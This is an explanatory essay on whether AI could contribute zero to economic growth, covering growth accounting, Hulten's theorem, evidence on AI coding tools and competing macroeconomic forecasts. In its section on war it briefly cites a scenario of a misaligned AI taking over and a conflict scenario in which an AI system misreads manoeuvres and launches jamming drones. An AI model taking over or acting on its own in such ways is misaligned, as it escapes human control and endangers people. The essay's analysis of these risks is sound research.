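# Could AI add nothing to growth? Coding tools, public backlash and a war over Taiwan

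## Three meanings of zero growth from AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise economic output by letting people produce the same goods and services with less work, or produce new ones. Economists and AI researchers who have estimated the effect nearly all expect it to be positive, but they disagree about its size. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collects forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Whether zero is plausible depends on which of three claims is meant.

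A *halt in AI progress* means that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, stop improving for years, though people keep using the existing ones. A *zero contribution* means that output grows no faster with AI than it would have without it. *Zero total growth* means that the economy stops growing or shrinks, whatever AI contributes.

Let g be the economy's growth rate and g₀ the rate it would have had without AI, so AI's contribution is g − g₀. A zero contribution means g = g₀, and zero total growth means g ≤ 0. A halt is in neither expression because it concerns the models themselves, and it affects output only through what people later do with them. Nobody can observe g₀, so every figure for AI's contribution depends on an estimate of it.

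Each of the three claims can be true even if the other two are false. If AI developers released nothing better than today's models for a decade, many firms that do not yet use AI would still adopt it, and output would still rise faster than it would have without AI. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and households, could continue long after the last technical improvement, because it can take decades. According to AI Frontiers, electrification took about 40 years and computerization about 20.

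AI would contribute nothing to growth if models improved every year, but only at things hardly anyone pays for, such as proofs in pure mathematics. The economy could still grow at the 2% it would have managed anyway. Total growth can also be zero in a year when AI contributes a great deal. If a recession would have shrunk output by 1% without AI, and improving AI adds one point, the economy doesn't grow. Swings of this size have usually had little to do with technology. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts only two years of US growth above 3.5% in *kurzweilomics revisited*: 2004, when the housing bubble was starting, and 2021, when the country was recovering from the COVID-19 recession.

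### What GDP and productivity measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. The economist Philip Trammell described it on the AI podcast The Inside View as the number of haircuts times the price of a haircut, plus the number of cars times the price of a car, and so on. Because only final products count, GDP includes a bakery's cake but not the eggs that went into it. It also excludes a cake that someone bakes at home for the family. Real GDP values everything at the prices of a fixed year, so that inflation does not look like growth.

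AI's effect on measured growth depends on how the growth rates of many products are combined into one. For consumption, real growth is the average of the growth rates of all individual goods, each weighted by its share of spending (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. A good with a 0.1% share can double in quantity in a year and add only 0.1 points. Rapid technical progress can therefore coincide with slow measured growth.

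GDP can also rise because more people work or firms buy more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Its growth is what remains of GDP growth after subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. The baseline in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that US GDP grows by 2% a year without AI. The labour force grows by 0.33% and labour earns 60% of income, which accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that growth. Capital grows by 2% and earns the other 40%, which accounts for 0.8 points. The remaining point is TFP growth. Because TFP is calculated from real GDP, it also leaves out whatever real GDP fails to capture.

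### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose that AI makes an economy 3% more productive and that firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth is about 0.3 percentage points a year higher for those ten years, then returns to its old rate. Output stays 3% higher than it would have been without AI. This is called a *level effect*, as opposed to a *growth effect*, which is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate.

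For the first decade, a level effect and a permanent rise in growth look the same in the statistics. After that they diverge. In an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a permanent rise of 0.3 percentage points makes output about 16% larger after fifty years, while the level effect leaves it 3% larger, the same as after ten. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a level effect, in which AI raises output by 7% over ten years, or 0.68% a year, and growth returns to its historical trend of 2.07% from 2036.

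AI Frontiers describes this as the usual pattern for technologies with uses across the whole economy, and lists the Industrial Revolution, electrification and computerization as examples. The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern badly. On The Inside View, Trammell cites estimates that output per person grew by around 0.1% a year before it and by about 2% a year afterwards, which is a clear growth effect. The historical record thus favours level effects for single technologies, with at least one large exception.

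New ideas drive long-run growth, but in the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time boost to research from AI does not produce a growth effect. They assume, as many growth economists do, that proportional gains become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. A one-time increase in research effort therefore lifts the stock of ideas to a higher level, and growth then returns to its old rate. Even in their most extreme scenario, where research input is about a third higher by 2030, the stock of ideas eventually rises only 10% above its path without AI, and the gain by 2030 is just 0.6%. They call their innovation effects a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. In this model, a growth effect requires research effort that keeps rising year after year, either because AI models keep improving or because more and more chips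 run them.

The first two meanings of zero are connected. If AI progress halted, AI would still contribute to growth while adoption continued. Its contribution would then shrink towards zero, unless a growing stock of chips let the same models keep doing more work.

### Hulten's theorem

To get from AI's effect on particular kinds of work to its effect on the whole economy, economists often use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simple form:

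gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If some work makes up 5% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 20%, TFP rises by about 1%, because a fifth of the resources that work used are now free for something else. Daron Acemoglu used this rule to forecast a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years.

Korinek and colleagues work through a larger case, using values for the start of 2030 from the middle of their three scenarios. Labour earns 60% of income. AI affects 30% of workers' tasks, and people use it in 40% of the instances of those tasks. The affected share of the economy is therefore 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 7.2%. The cost of each such instance falls by about 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying 0.072 by 0.45 gives 0.032, a TFP gain of roughly 3%. The model's exact solution is 0.029.

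The small gap arises because Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation. It uses the spending shares from before the change, and a large change alters them. How they move depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how readily the economy replaces one kind of work with another that has become cheaper. If s is the affected share and c is the fraction of the old cost that remains, then in a model of this kind, with wages and the cost of capital held fixed, the price of the economy's whole output falls from 1 to

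P = [1 − s + s·c^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

and output from the same inputs rises by a factor of 1/P. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which means that cheap work is a poor replacement for expensive work. Now let AI cut the cost of that 7.2% of the economy by 99% instead of 36%. Hulten's rule, applied to the logarithm of the cost, implies that output rises by about 39%. The exact formula gives 14%, because spending on the cheap work dwindles and the remaining work limits everything else. With σ = 2 the same cost cut would raise output about eightfold, since the economy would shift heavily towards whatever AI makes cheap. The rule is thus fairly safe for modest savings. For very large ones it can be badly wrong in either direction, and much of the dispute between modest and explosive forecasts concerns exactly this question of substitution.

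A second limitation is that the rule assumes the economy will find a use for the freed resources. Imas points out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that telephone operators replaced by automation could move to other jobs, but workers might not be able to if AI automated many sectors at once.

A gain in TFP is also different from a gain in GDP. In the 2030 scenario above, GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, but TFP rises by only about 3%. Most of the rest of the GDP gain comes from investment, because automated work needs capital, and the capital stock grows to about 14% above its path without AI.

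### What the value of coding tools can prove

AI's present value is easiest to see in programming. Under Hulten's rule, the contribution from programming is programmers' share of the economy multiplied by the percentage by which AI has cut the cost of their work. That share is positive, so if AI tools have lowered the cost, net of what the tools themselves cost, AI has already contributed something, though perhaps very little. The contribution would be exactly zero only if the savings were illusory or some loss elsewhere cancelled them.

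The saving has to occur in work that people actually do with AI. Showing that a model can perform a task is not enough. In a 2025 interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell gave an example that he credited to Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. A worker has to write an email explaining a problem and then discuss it on a call. An AI model could write the email faster, but the worker would then have to learn its wording before the call, so the quickest way to do both jobs is to write the email without AI. A forecaster who scored the two tasks separately would wrongly predict a large saving.

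Even a large saving today proves little about future growth. Imagine an economy with an output of 10,000 in which AI coding tools begin to save 30 a year. They add 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year. If they save 30 again the next year, they are just as useful but add nothing to growth, because output was already 30 higher the year before. To keep adding to growth, the saving has to keep rising, through wider use, better tools or new products that cheaper software makes possible. The value of today's coding tools therefore shows that AI has contributed something so far, but not that it will keep doing so. AI progress could still halt, and the savings would not protect the economy from a recession or a war.

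### War as a missing case

Growth economists studying AI have largely ignored war. On The Inside View, the interviewer asked Trammell whether AI would still count as "transformative" if it led to a war and growth stopped. Trammell said it would, since his definition includes a long-steady growth rate falling to zero. But he said the question hardly mattered for Trammell and Korinek's survey of the literature, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), because none of the growth-theory papers on transformative AI had taken such a scenario seriously: "It just doesn't show up on the tables." The interviewer described the survey as a year old, which dates the remark to about 2021. The lack of such models is not evidence that such a war is unlikely.

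Later work has filled part of the gap. When Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in September 2025, they described the "complete cessation of economic activity through catastrophic failure" as perhaps the most extreme form of economic transformation. They say this in the conclusion, but their table of long-run scenarios still has no row for war or zero growth. Trammell had also excluded conflict earlier that year in his post *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), where he asked what AI would do to growth "in a world not destroyed by conflict".

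Extinction has received more attention. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare scenarios of very fast growth with scenarios in which a misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out, and ask how much a society should pay to avoid extinction. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so their analysis doesn't cover a war that governments start, deliberately or by accident, with the help of AI. Korinek and colleagues say their model omits both catastrophic risks and ordinary business cycles.

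Imas considers how weak demand could make growth negative. In his example, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners of capital only 20%. AI cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 5%, and prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want and buy only a little more. Output drops from 100 to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before. Imas doubts this will happen, because it would require an extreme fall in labour's share, wealthy people who find nothing new to buy, and governments that do nothing while output collapses.

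Researchers outside growth theory have written much more about war. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), work on advanced AI and conflict has increased since Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, nearly all of it about great powers and the danger of catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of one such conflict, in which an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, at about $5.5 trillion, within a range of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. But it gives only a total for the damage, not estimates of output in the years before and after. There still seems to be no growth model in which AI brings on a war that most people survive and the economy then stagnates. Such a model would also leave out the reverse case, since a war that began for other reasons could stop AI.

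## What AI coding tools are worth today

Whether AI has added anything to output so far depends largely on whether it saves more in programming than the tools cost. The evidence comes from customers' payments, surveys of developers, randomised experiments and firms' own records, and most of it points to some saving. Estimates of the size vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things as output.

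### What customers pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding tool Claude Code, published its accounts in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. An amended filing reported another $17.0 billion for the third quarter. Growth is slowing, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts the quarterly rise in revenue at 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

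These figures cover everything Anthropic sells. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives an older figure for Claude Code alone, whose sales passed a rate of $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. That was roughly an eighth of Anthropic's total revenue, which ran at about $19 billion a year that quarter. Coding's total share was higher, because many developers use Claude through other companies' products, which pay Anthropic for each use.

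Most of the money comes from businesses with large bills. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. A firm that keeps paying that much presumably believes it gets its money's worth, but it could be mistaken. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) describes companies in "sticker shock" over AI and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 firms by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings below 10%. The survey asked about AI in general, and a saving of a few percent can still be worth more than the tool costs, though it is far less than vendors advertise.

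Revenue could also be a misleading measure if investors are covering part of the cost. Suppose a company sells a service for $70 that costs $100 to supply. Customers who value it at $80 will buy it, and the economy loses $20 on every sale. Anthropic was in roughly this position at the end of 2025, when it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. It took in $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Those computing costs include more than serving customers, so the service itself costs less to supply than these figures suggest.

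Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to expensive computing capacity that the company rented at short notice. The loss was about 3% of revenue, and Sacra notes that the quarter's costs included some $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Slightly higher prices would therefore have covered the cost of supply. Customers' investors could still be subsidising some sales, since some customers are start-ups spending money they have raised, and the five largest customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The objection about subsidies was strong in 2025, but it now applies to only part of the sales.

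### How many developers use the tools

More than 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026, according to a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure alongside a 2025 Google report that put adoption at 90%.

Estimates based on the code itself are lower, though they are also older. By the end of 2024, developers in the United States were writing around a third of new software functions with AI help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which reports on an analysis of more than 30 million contributions in the programming language Python. In February 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate that Claude Code alone was writing 4% of all public commits (bundles of changes that a developer saves together) on GitHub, the largest site for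 sharing code, twice the share of a month before. The 4% does not contradict the earlier third, because it counts only Claude Code's own commits and leaves out those that people wrote with AI suggestions.

Wide use of AI coding tools is weak evidence that they save time, because developers can badly misjudge whether a tool helps them, as an experiment in 2025 showed.

### Randomised experiments

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

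That result came from tools that are now well out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a second trial with newer ones. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so avoided the trial or left out the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

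A much larger set of trials had found a gain even with the earliest tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a random selection of these developers an assistant that suggested the next lines of code, and those developers completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

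These experiments used different developers and projects as well as different tools. METR's volunteers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left an AI tool less to contribute. Later evidence from a single company fits that explanation.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. A study by He and colleagues uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

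The company reached that level, though it took ten months. Active developers each wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose use of AI had not changed. After this adjustment, output was 1.46 times its earlier level.

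The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once in early 2026. Better AI models or something unrelated to AI might have caused it, so AI's full effect at the company is between about 1.5 and 2.1 times.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%. Most of the gain came later, as people used the tools more. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. This pattern suggests that AI causes the gain, but productive people may also use AI more. Two stricter statistical methods give an average effect of only 14% to 18% from adopting AI, and neither estimate is significant at the 5% level, so the evidence that AI raises output is stronger than the evidence for how much.

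Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That helps reconcile the slowdown METR found with the gains in other experiments.

The developers did produce more code. They could have met their managers' target by splitting each change into several small ones, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features rose faster than the total number of pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures what the code was worth to customers.

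A common objection is that AI only moves the work from writing code to reviewing it. At this company, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped by reviewing less carefully. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

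This had no visible effect on quality in the short run. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they did not follow AI-written changes with more bug fixes than new features. These measures would miss code that becomes hard to maintain after a few years, or a rare but serious failure. So far, overloaded reviewers have not cancelled the gain, but the company may have postponed some of the problems.

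These results come from a firm that had many new projects and did not limit its developers' spending on AI, so he and his colleagues treat them as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to finished software

More code is useful only if it ends up in software that people want. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with colleagues who may have been using AI undetected.

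The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on an assigned task alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before, but made only 2.8 times as many commits and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for people to use).

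Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage. People still have to decide what to build, check the changes and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

A simple case shows how tightly this limits output. Let x be the quantity of code and h the human effort that turns it into a release, both equal to 1 at first and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

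y = (½·x⁻³ + ½·h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited free code raises it by only 26%, because the human effort has not changed.

The number of releases may understate the gain, however. If developers submit 2.5 times as many pull requests but publish only 1.3 times as many releases, the average release contains almost twice as many changes. Those changes could include improvements that users value or features they didn't ask for.

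To see whether people use the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen on most of them since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to discover the good ones.

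The objection that more code does not mean more useful software is largely right so far for consumer apps. But the app stores leave out the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which many developers work on. A bank that automates a report, for example, saves money without releasing an app. We can't tell from the data whether gains of this kind are large.

Anthropic's own use of Claude is the most extreme case on record. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the filing. The 45-fold increase in the headline is in the amount of code per engineer since 2024, not productivity. On GitHub, a 17-fold rise in code came with only 30% more releases.

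Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimates Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development, far less than its share of the code. Anthropic is also an unusual firm, because its engineers built the model, they can use it at cost, and much of their code is new. The company was selling shares when it published the code figures. Those figures show what is technically possible in software, but they are little guide to what an insurer with thirty-year-old systems can expect.

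### The developer wage bill

The results of the productivity studies can be converted into a share of GDP using an estimate of what the economy spends on programming. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million software developers, testers and quality analysts in 2024, with median pay of about $131,000. That implies total wages of about $250 billion, or 0.9% of a GDP of about $29 trillion. Wages make up about 70% of what an American employer pays for a worker, so including benefits and payroll taxes raises the share to about 1.2%. A reasonable round figure for spending on programming is 1% of GDP.

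If AI saves 30% of that cost, Hulten's theorem gives a direct gain of 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3% of GDP. In the United States that is roughly $90 billion a year.

Comparing this with the studies requires converting their results into savings. A developer who produces 1.46 times as much can do the same work in 1/1.46, or 68%, of the time, which saves 32%. The table converts the other studies' results in the same way, assuming that every developer gets the same effect.

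| Evidence | Measured effect of AI | Saving on the same work | Direct gain, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Tasks take 19% longer | −19% | −0.2% |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more tasks | 21% | 0.2% |
| He and colleagues | 46% more pull requests | 32% | 0.3% |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 30% more releases | 23% | 0.2% |
| Demirer and colleagues, commits | 180% more commits | 64% | 0.6% |

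The last row is almost certainly too high, since commits are an intermediate step. The other rows also rest on generous assumptions. Developers design systems, attend meetings and train colleagues as well as write code, and if AI speeds up only half of their working time, the saving is about half as large. The saving must also cover the cost of the tools. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were using $856 worth of Claude Code a month by April 2026, or about $10,300 a year. That is 5% to 6% of what a typical American developer costs an employer, so a gross saving of 32% becomes a net saving of about 26%.

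A saving of 30% for all developers is therefore near the top of what the evidence supports for tools up to early 2026, and the tools are more likely worth between 0.1% and 0.3% of GDP. Later models may have raised that figure. For the tools to add nothing, the savings at ordinary firms would have to disappear once the cost of the tools and of any later repairs to the code is subtracted. The studies don't rule that out for some firms, but it is unlikely to be true on average when so many businesses keep increasing their spending on them.

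The gain also raises the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. If developers take three years to reach a saving of 30%, the gain adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in each of those years. Further savings could add more, but programming is too small a part of the economy for that to continue for long. In the previous section's substitution model, with the same elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by about 2% if programming became entirely free.

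### If cheaper software raises output elsewhere

The 0.3% already includes most of the benefits to banks, hospitals and factories. When a bank pays less for the same program, its saving is part of that figure. People sometimes add the saving again as a gain in banking, which counts it twice. The total rises only if cheaper software leads other industries to do something beyond buying the same programs for less.

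Software might replace other inputs, such as clerks or paper forms, but how easily it can do so hardly affects the gain from a saving of this size. With a 1% share and a 30% cost cut, the substitution formula gives a gain of 0.33% if the elasticity is 0.5, and 0.43% if it is 2.

Extra investment matters somewhat more. If capital earns 40% of income, as in Korinek and colleagues' baseline, a 0.3% productivity gain eventually raises GDP by 0.5% (0.3/0.6).

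Much larger effects are possible if software benefits people who do not pay for it. For example, a scheduling program might let a hospital treat more patients, and other hospitals might then copy the new way of working without buying the program. If the price of programming falls by 30% while spending on it stays at 1% of GDP, firms get 43% more software for the same money. If each 10% increase in software also raises output by 0.1% beyond what the buyers gain, these spillovers add nearly 0.4% to output, and the total gain is about 0.7% before any extra investment. If the spillovers are five times as strong, the total is about 2%.

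Nobody has yet measured such a spillover for software written with AI. There is no sign of one in the app stores, where people are not using new apps more than before. If it exists, it is probably in the internal software of large organisations, where it will take years to show up in the statistics. Even a total of 2% would be a one-time gain, not a lasting increase in the growth rate.

### Why coding is a poor guide to other work

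The economist Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics warned in an interview with Epoch AI against assuming that AI will save lawyers, accountants and scientists as much as it saves programmers. He said people in Silicon Valley are "only observing the very best application of technology, which is coding", and so risk overestimating how easily other organisations can put AI to use. In medicine, for example, he said AI can propose any number of new proteins, but a protein becomes a treatment only after regulators have approved it and doctors have learned to use it.

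Coding came first because code has a strict structure and developers had put enormous amounts of it online, from which the models could learn. A computer can also test immediately whether a program works, whereas it may take months to find out whether a legal argument or a business plan does. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced use of generative AI and caution that their estimates may not carry over to other fields. Even in software, where most releases don't need a regulator's approval, the gain shrank from 180% to 30% on the way to a finished product.

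Garicano's warning is about how far the gains will spread, not about what coding tools are worth today. He thinks that while AI needs a human supervisor, the supervisor limits what it can produce, so the gains stay small until AI can do a job unsupervised, and then they jump. If he is right, today's savings could understate later gains as well as overstate them, because they come from the period before the jump.

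The GitHub data show no such jump so far. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents by 20%, which together account for about all of the 30% gain, so autonomous agents added almost nothing. But people still had to review those agents' code before merging it, so the agents were not yet unsupervised in Garicano's sense. By early 2026 the company that He and colleagues studied had begun to let AI approve some changes by itself.

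## What today's models would add if they never improved

If no company ever releases a better model than those on sale at the end of 2026, the effect on growth will depend mostly on how far those models can still spread through work other than programming, because programming accounts for only about 1% of GDP.

### What would still change

As AI spread to more firms and more of their work, people would also get better at using it. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often, though the early users may have been more skilled to begin with.

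Firms could get more out of a model that never improved by having people correct its work at the right points. When other companies' software sent Claude requests automatically in November 2025, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that would take more than five, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Its success rate fell to 50% at tasks of about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, Anthropic estimates, the rate falls to 50% at around 19 hours, because users can correct mistakes along the way. Chat users may also bring Claude easier tasks, which could account for part of the difference.

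Companies would keep building products on the same models. Anthropic suspects that features such as file creation and memory of earlier chats led people in late 2025 to work through tasks with Claude more often, instead of handing over whole tasks.

Running costs would fall too, as chips and software became more efficient. Suppose a model saves $2 of a clerk's time on each invoice but costs $3 per invoice to run, so no firm uses it. If the running cost falls to $1, the same model saves a firm $1 on each invoice.

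Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote in a post quoted by AEI, a think tank, that AI could stop improving at the level of the best models of early 2025 and "we would have a decade of major changes". He did not say how much output would rise, but economists have estimated this for cases much like this one.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

The best-known low estimate is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. He applied Hulten's theorem to a few inputs, most of which appear in the economist Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

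1. AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy. Acemoglu took this figure from a 2023 study that rated which tasks language models could speed up.
2. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years. This figure came from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building and running a system with the wages it would save. The affected share of all work is then 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%.
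3. AI would cut labour costs on the affected work by 27%, the average result of an experiment on writing and another on customer support.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of producing things, and AI would leave the rest of the cost unchanged.

Multiplying the four gives the gain in TFP:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

That is 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

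Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. An easy task, as AI Frontiers explains, has a clear measure of success and a simple route to it, such as transcribing a recording. A hard task, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough, depends heavily on context, and it may be some time before anyone knows whether the answer was right. AI learns from examples of what people did, so Acemoglu expected it to do little better than an average person on hard tasks. Allowing for this lowered his estimate to 0.53%. He has called a gain of about that size "better than zero" but disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

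### Why other estimates are higher

Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, or 15% over ten years. They examined more than 900 occupations, assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, and estimated from this that it could take over as much as a quarter of current work. The ten years begin only once most businesses have adopted AI, so they did not forecast when the gain would arrive.

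In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that current models would add 1.8 points a year to growth if they never improved and the whole economy adopted them within ten years. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI cut the time by 80%. The researchers then weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the wages of their occupation. They assumed no gain for any task that did not appear in the conversations.

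Korinek and colleagues use newer and much more cautious inputs for mid-2026. In their data, people make significant use of Claude for tasks that make up 14% of the economy's work, with tasks where it only assists counted at half weight. In their lowest scenario, the gain on each use is 0.30 in logarithms, or a cost cut of about 26%. If these two values stayed fixed and people used AI every time they did one of these tasks, output per worker would rise by 0.14 × 0.30, or 4.2%. They did not calculate this figure.

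The estimates are easiest to compare as the share of work affected multiplied by the gain on that work. Multiplying that product by labour's share of income gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

| Estimate | Share of work affected | Gain on that work | Rise in output per worker | Points a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 0.27 | 1.2% | 0.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | up to 25% | 0.6 (implied) | 15% | 1.5 |
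| Anthropic, November 2025 | 11% (implied) | 1.6 | 18% | 1.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 inputs, full use | 14% | 0.30 | 4.2% | 0.4 |

Anthropic's gain is 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5, because a task that takes a fifth of the time is done five times as fast.

Goldman Sachs's estimate is about twelve times Acemoglu's, mainly because the bank assumes that AI affects more than five times as much work. Anthropic's is about fifteen times Acemoglu's, mainly because the company assumes six times the gain on each task. The remaining factor of more than two comes from the share of work, since Acemoglu expected firms to automate less than a quarter of the tasks that AI could help with, and Anthropic assumed that they would use it for every task seen in the conversations. A blog post, *AI Economics* (2026), overlooks this factor and attributes the whole difference between Anthropic and Acemoglu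 to the gain per task.

### Which inputs have held up

The 80% time saving is the weakest of these inputs. Claude had no data on the time people spent checking or rewriting its work after the conversation ended. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and have sometimes found that AI slowed people down. Claude was fairly good at estimating how long software tasks take without AI. Across 1,000 tasks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time developers actually took, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Most of the doubt concerns how long tasks take with AI, which that test did not cover.

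Anthropic lowered its 1.8-point figure two months later. According to The Decoder, allowing for the tasks at which Claude failed cut it to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Allowing for bottleneck tasks cut it to between 0.6 and 0.8, because AI does not speed up these tasks and they limit output however fast the others become. Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's institute, assumed gains per task about a quarter as large as the original study's. That change alone would cut 1.8 points to about 0.45.

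Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% cost cut fits newer evidence much better. It is almost the same as the 26% in Korinek and colleagues' lowest scenario, and it falls within the range of most of the coding experiments. Korinek and colleagues' highest starting value, 0.45, is equivalent to a 36% cost cut, so the newer evidence could justify raising Acemoglu's figure by about a third, but not tripling it.

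Newer evidence has overtaken Acemoglu's estimate that firms would find 23% of exposed work worth automating. Each computer vision system in that study had to be built for a single purpose, such as checking ingredients in a bakery, and a small firm could rarely recover the cost. A language model comes ready-made, and the same subscription can help with letters, spreadsheets and contracts. If firms eventually used AI for all of the 20% of work that Acemoglu counted as exposed, his other inputs would give a TFP gain of 3.1% instead of 0.71%, and a 5.4% rise in output per worker.

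The 20% is probably too low for today's models, since it describes what language models could do in 2023. The 14% in Korinek and colleagues' data is weak evidence against this, because it measures only what people already do with one company's product, and they call it conservative.

These corrections bring the estimates much closer together. With Korinek and colleagues' inputs, full use of current models would raise output per worker by about 4%. The increase is about 5% with Acemoglu's inputs if the 23% is left out, and 6% to 8% with Anthropic's revised figures. All three estimates are based on models that are already out of date, so the true figure for the models of December 2026 could be higher.

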